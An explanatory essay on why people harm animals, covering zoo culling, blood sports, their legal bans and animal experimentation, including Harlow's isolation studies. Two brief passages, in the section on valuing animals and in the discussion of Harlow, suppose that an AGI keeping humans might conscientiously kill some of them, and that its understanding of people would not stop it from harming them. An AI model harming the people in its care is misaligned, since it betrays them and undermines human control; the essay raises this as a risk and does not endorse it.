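Some zoo researchers want more killing of this kind. In the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*, the veterinary scientist Marcus Clauss argues that contraception deprives animals of a basic drive and leaves zoos with ageing populations that cannot sustain themselves. Surplus animals can also replace meat from slaughterhouses, and one German zoo gets up to 30% of its carnivores' meat this way. Clauss also worked on the study of ageing populations. Eight of its nine researchers work for zoos or have close ties to them, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in how the public judges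 killing as a solution.

### Do zoos save species and teach visitors?

The conservation defence is strongest for species that have lost their habitat. People may need decades to restore a forest or stop poaching, and a species that dies out in the wild in the meantime can return only if somebody has kept it breeding elsewhere. The International Union for Conservation of Nature recommends such care for more than 2,700 animal species. On this view, confining some individuals is justified because it can prevent the permanent loss of a species.

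The cruel trade in wild animals unintentionally helped to save Przewalski's horse. In 1901 Hagenbeck's suppliers caught about fifty foals in Mongolia, and 28 reached Hamburg alive. The species later disappeared from the wild. The horses that conservationists have returned to Mongolia since 1992 descend from about a dozen wild ancestors, most of them caught around 1901.

But such successes do not justify keeping every animal on show. Releases need suitable habitat, protection from people and years of preparation, so Meireles and colleagues do not think releases can absorb a steady surplus. Most zoo populations are also small, with 79% of those in North America and 63% of those in Europe having fewer than 150 animals in 2023. The share of breeding females was falling in more than three-quarters of the populations of species that zoos call high priority, and Meireles and colleagues saw no sign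 that zoos had managed their reproduction differently. If conservation governed zoo management, these species should be breeding better than the rest.

In Live Science's *Zoo Elephants Die Very Young*, the conservation geneticist George Amato said that the real threat of extinction for elephants is in the wild, from habitat loss and the ivory trade. By his account, zoo deaths are a lesser threat to the species, but this also suggests that protecting wild herds matters more than keeping elephants in zoos.

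Zoos also defend themselves as places of education. McNally, Webb and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of visiting zoos and aquariums* and found an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average visitor would score above about 66% of the comparison group. *What Do We Know About Children's and Adolescents' Formal and Non-Formal Learning in the Zoo?* (2025) breaks down these results and reports that an ordinary visit improved knowledge by 0.56 standard deviations but attitudes by only 0.21.

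Visitors do learn something, but it is less clear that they help animals as a result. In 82% of the studies, researchers measured the effect only straight after the visit or activity. *What Is the Zoo Experience?* (2019), another review, concludes that new knowledge rarely leads to new conservation action, though people who had watched dolphin programmes reported doing more three months later. Many studies also lack a control group. To show that education requires captive animals, researchers would need to compare zoo visitors with people who had learned about the same species in another way, such as from a film.

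### Valuing an animal and overriding what it wants

The Nuremberg zoo gave its baboons food, medical care and an enclosure that it had enlarged in 2009. It valued the species, took the animals' need to breed seriously and deliberated for years before it killed twelve of them. The killing did not require cruelty or indifference, and an AGI that kept people could be equally conscientious and still kill some of them.

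Zoos sometimes override an animal's wishes for its own good, as when a vet sedates a lion to treat a bad tooth. But surplus killing, display and many transfers between zoos mainly serve other ends, such as the breeding programme or the visitors. One baboon can often replace another in a breeding programme, but this doesn't benefit the baboon that dies. Faunalytics' *Do Zoos Value Animals As Individuals?* summarises research at zoos in the United States, France and South Korea. These zoos considered the welfare of individual animals but gave priority to conservation.

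Animals cannot tell keepers what they want, but their behaviour provides some evidence that keepers can act on. Bandeli and colleagues suggest linking enclosures so that wandering carnivores can choose where to spend their time, and giving them control over things like warmth, food and whether they can see visitors. They also suggest that zoos could phase out species that cope badly and use the space for those that do well. Zoos that took this advice might have to give up some of their most popular animals, including polar bears.

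## Why did people enjoy blood sports, and why were many banned?

Unlike zoo visitors, who rarely see an animal die, spectators at a blood sport watch animals get injured. People travel or pay to attend, or bet on the outcome. They might be attracted by the contest, the chance to win money or a day out with friends, rather than by the animals' pain.

### The sports and their audiences

In bear-baiting, handlers chained a bear to a post and set dogs on it while spectators bet on the result. Bull-baiting worked in much the same way. People of every rank attended. Queen Elizabeth I watched a baiting of thirteen bears in 1575, and ordinary Londoners paid to stand in the public arenas. In cockfights, two cocks, often with metal spurs tied to their legs, fought until one died or couldn't go on. Cockfights also drew gentlemen and labourers in eighteenth-century England.

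In a Spanish bullfight, riders with lances and men with barbed sticks wound the bull before the matador kills it with a sword. In fox hunting, riders follow a pack of hounds that tracks a fox by scent and kills it if they catch it. Landowners usually led English hunts, farmers rode with them, and villagers followed on foot. Foxes take lambs and poultry, so the sport met some practical need, but keeping hounds and horses is an expensive way to control foxes.

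### Pleasure inherited from predators

The psychologist Victor Nell, in *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), traces the pleasure to predation. Chasing and killing prey is exhausting and dangerous, so evolution had to make it rewarding even before the predator ate. Over millions of years, the prey's struggles, cries and blood regularly came just before food. These signs became rewarding in themselves through conditioning, just as a dog comes to be excited by the sound of its bowl. Nell calls them the "pain-blood-death complex" and argues that human hunters inherited the response.

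Nell defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting pain, which requires some understanding that the victim has a mind. He therefore thinks it came later, about 1.5 million years ago at the earliest. Rulers eventually made use of cruelty, as in the Roman arena, where the shows entertained the public and displayed the emperor's power.

Nell's best evidence comes from experiments that electrically stimulate animals' brains. Stimulating some sites makes an animal stalk and bite quietly, without signs of anger. Animals will choose to stimulate these sites themselves, but they soon learn to switch off the current at sites that produce rage. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose work Nell relies on, attributed the quiet attack to a general "SEEKING" system that also drives exploration and curiosity. If he is right, the excitement of a hunt is closely related to curiosity.

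Several researchers disputed the central claim of Nell's article in replies published alongside it. The psychologist Albert Bandura cited experiments in which people usually became less aggressive when they could see or hear their victim's pain. He also cited a study of American television that found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) between how violent a programme was and how many people watched it. Both results are hard to reconcile with the theory that signs of pain reward nearly everyone.

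Others argued that Nell had misread the hunt. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt objected that dopamine, the brain chemical in Nell's account, drives pursuit and is not itself pleasure, so a predator may be eager to kill without enjoying the prey's suffering. Spee Kosloff, Jeff Greenberg and Sheldon Solomon pointed out that hunting cultures generally teach people to kill cleanly, which would be hard to explain if people hunted to see animals in pain. The neuroscientist Boris Kotchoubey argued that Nell's long list of atrocities proved only that some people enjoy cruelty.

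Other replies gave Nell some support. Harold Herzog and Arnold Arluke, who study relations between people and animals, cited a survey in which two-thirds of male undergraduates had taken part in animal abuse. Most of them presumably grew into peaceful adults. The child psychiatrist Sebastian Kraemer suggested that small children may hurt a creature partly out of curiosity about how much it can stand or what is inside it.

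In his response, Nell conceded that predation is probably only one root of cruelty, and that fighting between members of the same species is another. He also accepted that the goal of hunting is to kill the prey, and that blood and pain accompany that goal. His theory may explain why a chase or a fight easily holds people's attention. But it cannot explain why bullfighting thrived in Spain but not in Sweden, or why England gave up bear-baiting within a few generations, since human nature did not change in that time.

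### Status in the Balinese cockfight

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave a social explanation for the appeal of cockfighting in *Deep Play* (1972). In 1958 he began studying a village of about 500 people in Bali, where men held cockfights every two or three days. He concluded that the men were fighting one another through their birds. Women did not watch, which was unusual on an island where men and women did most things together.

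Owners bathed their cocks in herbs and flowers, massaged the birds' legs and fed them maize picked over more carefully than the owners' own food. They then sent the birds to fight with steel spurs four or five inches long, and the winning bird's owner took the dead loser home to eat.

Each match had a central bet between the two owners, always at even odds, and many smaller bets among the crowd. In the 57 matches for which Geertz had exact figures, the central bet averaged 85 ringgits, when a labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day. An owner raised this money with relatives and other allies.

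Jeremy Bentham called gambling for such high stakes "deep play" and considered it irrational, because losing a large sum hurts more than winning it pleases. Suppose that every doubling of a man's fortune is worth the same to him. If he has £1,000 and bets £500 on a coin toss, he ends up with either £1,500 or £500. That gamble is worth the same to him as a guaranteed £866 or so (√(1,500 × 500)), so taking the bet is as bad as losing £134.

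Geertz argued that the Balinese staked their honour as well as their money on cockfights, and that a match meant more when losing would hurt. This resembles the costly signalling of trophy hunters, except that Balinese rank was mostly inherited. A man could affirm his standing or suffer a public insult through a match, but the result didn't change his rank.

The betting supports this account. A man almost never bet against a relative's cock, and usually backed it even if he expected it to lose. Villagers supported local birds against outsiders. Men in a formal feud bet heavily against each other. When the two cocks had no connection to local groups, the betting was slow and the crowd was bored. Those matches were just as bloody, so most of the men had evidently come for more than the blood.

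Geertz stated most of these patterns as facts without publishing the figures behind them. *Deeper Play* (2015), a critique of his method, notes that Geertz's essay has very little detailed description after its first few pages. Plain gambling may also have mattered more than he acknowledged. In *Cock Fights and the Balinese Male Psyche*, a later visitor describes a hired driver who bet on the fights until his passengers pulled him away.

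Status also doesn't explain why the birds had to die, since men could have staked their honour on a race. Geertz explains the killing partly by religion. Every cockfight was also a blood sacrifice to demons, and no temple festival was supposed to begin without one.

### People who enjoy hurting

Some people may simply enjoy causing harm more than others do. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested this on psychology students, 71 of whom provided usable data. About 73% were women. The students answered a questionnaire about enjoying other people's pain, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". They then had to choose one of four unpleasant tasks:

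| Task | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Killing bugs | 26.8% |
| Helping the experimenter kill bugs | 26.8% |
| Cleaning dirty toilets | 33.8% |
| Enduring pain from ice water | 12.7% |

Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live woodlice, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the woodlice into the grinder and run it. The machine made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the woodlice away from the blades, and none were harmed. Students who chose toilets or ice water did not have to do those tasks.

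The students who chose to kill had the highest average sadism scores. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly double the odds of a more sadistic choice, after the researchers adjusted for gender, fear of bugs and three other unpleasant personality traits. Sensitivity to disgust did not explain the result. The odds ratio for one point on the scale was 3.41, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.09 to 10.76, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

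Among students with high scores, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another task. Students with low scores showed no such difference. This fits the idea that cruelty pleases some people, but the students picked their own tasks, so the experiment cannot show that killing caused the pleasure. High scorers who missed the chance to kill may have been disappointed.

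Buckels and colleagues ran a second experiment in which students played a computer game and could blast an opponent with noise. The opponent was fictitious and never retaliated. Some students had to finish a boring letter-counting task before each blast, and only those with higher sadism scores tended to do this work to hurt the opponent.

Blood sports would attract people like this, but probably could not have depended on them. Cockfighting in Bali was popular with most of the men in a village, and its leading figures were respected members of the community. The students made their choices with no friends or rivals involved and no money at stake. Status can keep a cruel sport going even if few of the people there enjoy the pain, as long as the rest don't mind it much.

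### Art, courage and the countryside

Defenders of blood sports think all three explanations leave out what the sports mean to the people who love them. The philosopher Nick Zangwill made this point in reply to Nell and referred readers to Ernest Hemingway on bullfighting and Roger Scruton on fox hunting.

Admirers of bullfighting see it as an art, closer to a tragedy than to a football match. The audience knows that the bull will almost certainly die, and judges how calmly and gracefully the matador works within reach of its horns. This takes courage because the danger is real. Admirers also argue that the bull spends several years on open pasture, a longer and freer life than most beef cattle have, and that nobody would breed such bulls without bullfights. In their view, people who eat meat but object to bullfighting only want the killing to happen where they can't see it.

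Defenders of fox hunting appeal more to community. They say a hunt brings together landowners, farmers and villagers who might otherwise rarely meet, supports rural jobs and gives people a close knowledge of the land. They add that farmers would kill foxes anyway, and that hounds either kill a fox quickly or leave it unhurt, while a shotgun may only wound it. A British government inquiry in 2000 found that hunting seriously compromised the fox's welfare, but also found problems with the other legal methods of killing foxes.

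The comparison with shotguns is an argument about pest control, and its strength does not depend on whether anyone enjoys hunting. Most of what people value in a hunt does not require a fox. In drag hunting, hounds follow an artificial scent, and riders still have the horses, the countryside and the company. Bullfighting is harder to adapt because many of its followers regard the kill as the climax of the performance. The bull's death matters to them, even if they take no pleasure in its pain.

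### How Britain banned animal fights and hunting with hounds

The British Parliament rejected a bill against bull-baiting in 1800. William Windham, the Secretary at War, argued that it was unfair for gentlemen who hunted to take away the amusements of the poor. An 1822 law protected cattle from cruelty, but the courts ruled that it did not cover bulls.

An early restriction on baiting, a police measure for London, punished people who kept places for baiting and cockfighting within five miles of Temple Bar. The clause cited the danger to the peace from "idle and disorderly Persons" who gathered there, and did not mention the animals' suffering.

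The *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835 replaced that clause with a national ban, though fox hunting carried on. Parliament now gave cruelty as a reason, but it also called the fighting pits "great Nuisances" to their neighbours and said they corrupted the people who went there. Anyone who ran such a place, took admission money or helped with the fights could be fined between ten shillings and five pounds for each day. Half the fine went to the poor of the parish. The other half, plus costs, went to whoever brought the prosecution, which made it easier for campaigners to enforce the law.

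Later laws went further. The *Town Police Clauses Act, 1847* let officials in the towns it covered send police into fighting pits to arrest anyone who had no lawful excuse for being there. The *Protection of Animals Act 1911* put causing an animal fight, or assisting at one, in the same list of offences as beating and torturing animals. A later amendment made it an offence to attend a fight without a reasonable excuse.

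Hunting with hounds remained legal throughout Britain until Scotland banned it in 2002. England and Wales followed with the Hunting Act 2004, which the House of Commons passed by overriding the House of Lords. Many hunts then took up trail hunting, in which hounds follow a scent laid in advance. Opponents say this is often a cover for hunting real foxes, and the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to ban trail hunting.

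### Bullfighting laws in Latin America and Spain

Colombia passed a law in 2024 that will end bullfighting in 2027 and help people who earn their living from it. The country's Constitutional Court upheld the law in September 2025 and extended the ban to cockfighting. In March 2025, Mexico City's legislature kept bullfights legal but banned killing or wounding the bull. Bullfighting supporters protested that this would destroy the event.

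Spain's national institutions have mostly protected bullfighting. Catalonia voted to ban it in 2010, but Spain's Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2016 because the national parliament had declared bullfighting part of the country's cultural heritage. The culture minister abolished the national bullfighting prize in 2024, but in October 2025 the lower house of parliament refused to debate a citizens' petition, signed by more than 600,000 people, to remove the heritage protection. Unlike the recent Latin American measures, which are mainly about the animals, the Spanish dispute is also about national identity and regional power.

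### Sympathy, shame and respectability

Nell explains the decline of public cruelty by a long change in European feelings that the sociologist Norbert Elias described in 1939. Medieval warriors could openly enjoy violence. As kings grew stronger, these men became courtiers, who had to control themselves to win favour at court. Strong states also made everyday life more peaceful. Over generations, restraint became automatic, and people felt shame or disgust at things their ancestors had enjoyed. Elias later applied this to English fox hunters, who left the killing to their hounds and took most of their pleasure from the chase.

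Elias's account helps explain why people came to be revolted by cruelty that had once seemed normal, but it is less helpful in explaining why some sports were banned so much earlier than others. If growing disgust had been the only cause, Parliament should have objected as much to hounds tearing a fox apart as to terriers doing the same to a badger.

Social historians have therefore paid more attention to class. In his 1973 study of English popular recreations, Robert Malcolmson describes how evangelical Christians, employers and magistrates turned against working people's rowdy sports because they wanted sober workers and quiet streets. The gentry who had once sponsored these events stopped doing so. The clergyman Sydney Smith joked in 1809 that the Society for the Suppression of Vice should openly limit itself to the vices of people with less than £500 a year. Class feeling could also turn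 people against the sports of the rich. After the vote on the Hunting Act, the Labour MP Peter Bradley, who supported it, admitted that the struggle had partly been class war.

Campaigners such as Richard Martin, who promoted the 1822 law, plainly cared about the animals. But they succeeded more easily when they had support from people who disliked the crowds at blood sports.

Sympathy played even less of a part in the ban on cockfighting in Bali. According to Geertz, Indonesia's elite worried about peasants gambling away their money, wasted time and what foreigners would think. He does not list the birds' suffering among their reasons.

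The desire to be respectable can restrain people who feel nothing for the victim, but only from practices that respectable people despise. Before the Dutch conquered Bali, princes sponsored cockfights and a man had a civic duty to bring a cock to the important ones, so this desire helped keep the fights going. Shame can also lead people to hide a cruel practice instead of giving it up, as the Balinese did when they moved most of their fights to secluded corners of the village.

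### Did people lose the taste, or did the law stop them?

At first, most of the people the law stopped still wanted to carry on. Stamford in Lincolnshire held a yearly bull-running, in which a crowd chased a bull through the streets, and it continued for several years after the 1835 Act. It ended around 1840, after the authorities sent in soldiers and London police and the townspeople grew tired of paying for them.

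The police in Bali were much less persistent. During Geertz's stay, police armed with machine guns raided a large cockfight. The village chief, who had organised it, jumped into the river and claimed he had been bathing. The police fined him 300 rupiah, which the villagers paid together, and the cockfights continued.

A ban that lasts can still change what people want. Children who never go to a baiting don't learn its rules from their parents or make friends there, and nobody admires them for owning a good fighting dog. By contrast, Herzog and Arluke describe how boys at cockfights in the Appalachian mountains learned the sport by staging small fights with discarded roosters. In Britain today, hardly anyone campaigns to bring back bear-baiting, though some people still hold illegal dogfights.

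It is harder to tell whether the law reduced people's interest, because by then they had other entertainments and the gentry had already withdrawn their support. Colombia will provide a clearer test after 2027, when its bullfighting ban takes effect, because bullfights still have a loyal following in some of its cities.

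## How much animal experimentation comes from curiosity?

Laboratory research is easier to defend than bullfighting because it can lead to treatments for disease. Few researchers take pleasure in the harm. Katharine Shapcott, a neuroscientist who works with primates, told Undark that nobody enjoys hurting animals but that the work is important. Most scientists accept the pain in order to find something out, and how much of it comes from curiosity depends on why they want to find out.

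### The official counts

British law regulates any scientific procedure that may cause a living vertebrate, or a cephalopod such as an octopus, at least as much pain or distress as a skilfully given injection. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) reports 2.54 million such procedures, the lowest total under the current law, which dates from 1986. Of these, 1.22 million only created or bred genetically altered animals, mostly mice, and the rest were experiments.

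The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) covers the European Union and Norway in 2023 and counts the breeding of genetically altered animals separately.

| | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other uses | 1.32 million | 8.08 million |
| Basic research | 54% | 34% |
| Applied research | 26% | 37% |
| Testing that regulators require | 19%, including routine production | 13% |
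| Routine production, such as antibodies | Counted above | 5% |
| Other, such as training and conservation | 1% | 11% |
| Mild suffering or less | 66% | 52% |
| Moderate suffering | 29% | 36% |
| Severe suffering | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Animal never woke from the anaesthetic | 4% | 3% |

Most surgery with good pain relief afterwards counts as moderate. A severe procedure does major harm to the animal's health, for example by causing a long illness in which it needs help to eat and drink. The Commission warns against comparing countries by severity, because some do more of the harsher kinds of work. Britain's figure can also change quickly, and was 3.4% in 2024.

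Severe suffering is common in both required testing and basic research. In the European figures, regulatory testing made up 13% of all uses but 20% of the severe ones. Basic research on the nervous system, the immune system and cancer made up 19% of all uses and 27% of the severe ones.

American figures are much less informative. The US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, lists 751,355 animals for fiscal year 2025 in its *Annual Report Summary* (2026). Laboratories held 121,381 of these without using them in experiments, and 48,436 went through painful procedures without pain relief. The count leaves out fish and almost all laboratory rats and mice. It also doesn't record what the experiments were for, so the share of American animal use that is basic research is unknown. The pain categories show whether animals received drugs for pain, not how much they suffered.

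*Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (Carbone, 2021) tries to fill the largest gap in the national count, the number of rats and mice. At 16 large research institutions, rats and mice made up 99.3% of the mammals. If the same share holds nationally, the 780,070 other mammals in the national count imply about 111 million rats and mice a year. The result is very sensitive to this share, and 99.6% would give more than 190 million. Carbone considers an earlier estimate of 14.6 million for all American laboratory animals too low, since the 16 institutions alone reported 5.6 million.

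### Why "basic research" is only a rough measure

The Home Office classifies research as basic by the project's aim, regardless of the scientist's motives. Nearly a quarter of Britain's basic research procedures concern the nervous system, and 14% concern cancer. Governments and charities fund cancer biology largely because they hope for treatments. A scientist who studies it may hope for the same, and probably also wants a permanent job and more grants.

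Much basic research serves health if we judge it by what its funders want, even when the researcher is simply curious. A chemist at a drug company may also care more about how a molecule works than about whether the company ever sells it.

The study of animal behaviour and biology is probably the field closest to pure curiosity. It accounted for about 270,000 uses of animals in Europe in 2023, or 3% of the total. The share for all curiosity-driven work is higher, because many people study brains and immune systems out of fascination, but it is probably below the 34% for basic research as a whole. The official counts don't allow a narrower estimate.

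An experiment's procedure doesn't show why someone carried it out. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle put live animals in a glass vessel and pumped out the air to see how they responded. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research*, a history, says that public demonstrations of the experiment became very popular in the eighteenth century, more as entertainment than as science. The experiment had become display, but the animals still gasped for air as they had for Boyle. The same history describes early experimenters who were distressed by what they did to conscious animals and defended it as a sacrifice for humankind.

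### Harry Harlow's monkeys

In the 1950s, many psychologists believed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them, and that too much affection makes a child dependent. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. He took rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and housed each one with two dummies, one of wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. In the version that *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes, only the wire dummy provided food. The infants still spent far more time clinging to the cloth one, so food could not be the main source of their attachment.

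Harlow then went further and isolated infant monkeys. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of this research, distinguishes partial isolation, in which an infant lived alone in a cage but could see, hear and smell other monkeys, from total isolation, in which it could not. Harlow and his colleagues kept infants in total isolation for three, six or twelve months. They reported in 1965 that one of six monkeys isolated for three months refused to eat after its release and died five days later. The others in that group recovered fairly well, but six months of isolation did lasting damage, and twelve months left the monkeys with almost no social behaviour. Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* describes infants from Harlow's experiments rocking and injuring themselves.

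Female monkeys raised in isolation would not mate normally, so Harlow's laboratory restrained some of them for mating in a device he called a "rape rack". Many of these mothers ignored or attacked their infants, and a few killed them. To study depression, Harlow also kept young monkeys alone for weeks in the "pit of despair", a steel chamber with sloping sides.

The cloth-mother experiments supported the British psychiatrist John Bowlby's theory of attachment and helped persuade hospitals and children's homes that infants need to be held. The total isolation experiments are harder to justify, because Bowlby had already concluded in 1951, from studies of children in institutions, that losing a mother's care could do lasting harm. Harlow's defenders can reply that those children had often also been ill or badly fed, and that only an experiment could separate these causes. Harlow and his student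 Stephen Suomi later found that monkeys isolated for six months could largely recover if they lived with younger, normally raised monkeys.

Even in a case as extreme as Harlow's, curiosity was mixed with other motives. Harlow wanted to know the answers, but he also wanted recognition. In a 1974 newspaper interview, he said he cared only whether the monkeys gave him something he could publish, and that he had never loved them. This may have been partly a pose, since he enjoyed shocking people. His funders hoped for progress on mental illness.

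Few people would defend the harshest of these experiments today. The review of early rearing says ethical rules would most likely forbid them. Popular Science's *These 1950s experiments showed us the trauma of parent-child separation* reports that experts consider the separation studies too unethical to repeat, even on monkeys. *Virtue, Vice, and Voracious Science*, an essay on the ethics of primate research, calls the studies "torturous, but highly influential". Scientific American argues that milder forms of the same work continue and should stop.

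John Gluck joined Harlow's laboratory as an enthusiastic graduate student in the late 1960s and later became a critic. *Harry F. Harlow and animal research* (Gluck, 1997) says that Harlow did much to persuade people that monkeys have rich inner lives, yet seemed to ignore what this implied for how he treated them. The experiments were informative only if an infant monkey's distress resembled a child's, but a closer resemblance also made them harder to justify. Harlow understood his monkeys' emotions unusually well and used that understanding to design ways of making them suffer, so an AGI's understanding of people would not be enough to protect them either.

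### Killing a fish for science

Harlow was unusual, but ordinary people will also harm an animal if they think science requires it. The psychologists Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian tested this in *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority* (2021). They adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger.

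This time the victim was a 53-centimetre robotic fish, swimming in a tank across the room, that participants thought was alive. Researchers told them the study would help Alzheimer's research by testing how a drug affected the fish's learning, and that the drug was painful and, at high doses, lethal. Each of twelve buttons made a motorised syringe inject another dose into the water. Labels gave the chance that the fish would die, which rose from 0% at the first button to 50% at the sixth and 100% at the twelfth. Participants could also see and hear the fish's heartbeat becoming distressed. If they hesitated, an assistant asked them to continue.

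Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation* reports that in the first version of the experiment, with 151 people, 23% refused to begin and 55% gave all twelve doses. In the second, with 150 people, 28% gave none and 44.5% gave all twelve. According to Bègue and Vezirian, between 1% and 6% stopped at each step in between, so most people decided at the start.

Before the second experiment, half the participants wrote three things they liked about science, three reasons it mattered and three things they had in common with scientists. The other half wrote about the problems with science and how they differed from scientists. Those who had written in favour of science gave more doses. Participants also gave more doses if they approved of social hierarchies or thought humans were more valuable than other species.

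Bègue and Vezirian conclude that participants were helping with a project they believed in, rather than blindly obeying an authority, as Milgram had thought. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, 2022) supports this with two experiments using an online version of Milgram's task. People went further when they thought they were advancing neuroscience than when they thought they were advancing social science.

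This is good evidence that respect for science weakens people's reluctance to cause harm. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the participants had little reason to wonder how well a fish would learn and may have been thinking of patients with Alzheimer's disease. In a survey of 1,598 people from the same research, those with a favourable view of science were more willing to accept harm to some for the good of others, and this helped explain their support for animal experiments. To isolate curiosity, researchers would have to repeat the fish experiment with a question that had no medical use.

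The laboratory setting may have an effect of its own. In The Conversation's *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals*, Bègue, Vezirian and the psychologist Brock Bastian report that people credit animals with less of a mind when they think of them as laboratory animals. Harlow's case suggests that this belief makes harm easier but is not necessary for it.

### The Pandora effect

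Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan studied curiosity more directly in *The Pandora Effect* (2016), testing whether people would do something unpleasant just to resolve an uncertainty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens supposedly left over from another study. Some of the pens gave an electric shock. For some students, red stickers marked the five pens that gave a shock and green stickers the five that did not. For the others, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some had batteries.

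Students who knew what each pen did clicked about one of the five green pens (20%) and two of the five red ones (40%). Students clicked about five of the ten yellow pens, each of which could be either kind. If uncertainty had no appeal of its own, the rate for yellow pens should have fallen between the other two, at two to four pens.

In another experiment, people clicked buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those who mostly faced unmarked buttons clicked about 39 of 48, compared with 28 for those who mostly knew what they would hear. The group with mostly unmarked buttons also felt worse afterwards. People uncovered fewer pictures of insects when they first had to predict how seeing them would feel.

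Later work only partly supports this. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* found no clear preference for shocks of uncertain strength when people could choose among several types. But most participants tried every type, and many said in interviews that they had been curious. The result stated in the title of *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* fits the chalkboard experiment. Curiosity seems to be more like an itch than a pleasure, so it could be hard to satisfy by offering people something nicer to do.

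Hsee has suggested that the same urge may affect scientists. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, he asks whether people alter genomes and develop weapons partly to satisfy curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. His experiments cannot answer this, because the people who clicked hurt only themselves, and only slightly. People may be more careful when somebody else would be hurt. In 2014 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues found that most people gave up more money to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. The study did not test whether people would be as careful with a mouse.

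### The defence of basic research

The best argument for experiments without a planned use is that nobody can plan the most important discoveries. In 1889 two physicians in Strasbourg, Oskar Minkowski and Josef von Mering, removed a dog's pancreas to settle a question about fat digestion. The dog began to urinate constantly, and Minkowski found sugar in its urine. The two had discovered that losing the pancreas causes diabetes. In 1921 researchers in Toronto, again using dogs, extracted insulin from the pancreas, and within a year they were treating children who would otherwise have died.

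Minkowski could not have named insulin if he had been required to state a medical benefit in advance. Supporters of basic research infer that a society that funded only research with foreseeable benefits would lose many unforeseeable ones. On this view, curiosity-driven research does improve health, but through thousands of experiments taken together, most of which lead nowhere. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps supplied figures for this argument in 1976, when they traced ten major advances in heart and lung medicine back to 529 key papers and judged that 41% of these had no clinical aim at the time.

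This method starts from successes, so it cannot show how often curiosity leads to one. In a 2003 study, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues instead started with 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals around 1980, in which researchers had promised a medical use. Two decades later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was in wide use. Not all of the papers involved animals.

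In 2024, Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues examined 367 treatments that scientists had tested in animals. Half went on to some kind of human study, but only 5% won regulatory approval. When researchers tested a treatment in both animals and humans, positive animal results matched positive human results 86% of the time. Both figures can be right if many early human trials are small and overstate the benefits, or if treatments fail later for other reasons, such as cost or side effects. Vezirian, Bastian and Bègue-Shankland cite an older and harsher survey of 20 systematic reviews, only two of which found animal experiments useful.

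Most of this evidence concerns whether treatments that work in animals also work in people. The case for basic research depends less on this, because experiments like Minkowski's on a dog don't test drugs. A few discoveries as valuable as insulin could outweigh a great many failures, at least for someone willing to weigh benefits to people against harms to animals.

This argument could excuse any experiment, including the pit of despair, because nobody can prove that a piece of knowledge will never be useful. Anyone who relies on the argument also needs a rule about how much suffering a remote chance of benefit can justify.

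### Replacement, reduction and refinement

The usual rule, from a 1959 book by the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch, is that researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number of animals they use, and refine their procedures to cause less suffering. Replacements include cell cultures, computer models and studies of human volunteers.

Reduction is largely a matter of statistics. A researcher needs roughly 16(*s*/*d*)² animals in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between them, where *s* is the standard deviation among individual animals. If *s* equals *d*, that means 16 animals per group. A more precise measurement that halves *s* would reduce the number to four. But a laboratory that uses too few animals may harm them without getting a reliable answer.

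Many countries also require approval before an experiment. German authorities must check whether other methods could achieve the same purpose, as BfR's *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time* explains. In Britain, scientists who want to use cats, dogs, horses or primates must show that no other species would do. Review bodies there weigh expected harm against expected benefit. Salter, in a thesis on the British system, criticises this review for coming late in a project's design, when it mostly deals with scientific and welfare risks. The 28 members of the public in Salter's focus groups saw more value in an earlier, broader discussion.

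These rules don't fully guard against experiments done from curiosity. Under replacement, reduction and refinement, scientists don't have to justify their question, much as Francione says judges take the use of animals for granted. Weighing harm against benefit does test whether the question justifies the harm, but new knowledge counts as a benefit, so an experiment done from curiosity can pass. A clear advantage of review is that it makes researchers predict the harm before they cause it. In Hsee and Ruan's insect experiment, predicting the consequences made people less inclined to look.

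### Official plans to phase out animal tests

Governments have recently gone beyond these rules by setting dates for replacing some animal tests. Britain's plan, *Replacing animals in science*, published in November 2025, sets its first deadlines for required safety tests. Britain aimed to use only alternatives to the standard rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants in medicines by the end of 2025, and aims to do the same by the end of 2026 for the skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy tests that British rules require.

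These early targets require very little change. The Home Office recorded no procedures in 2025 for the fever test, and none to meet British requirements on skin or eye irritation. It recorded 31 for skin allergy, all on mice and all to meet European requirements. The later targets are harder and cover safety studies on dogs and primates.

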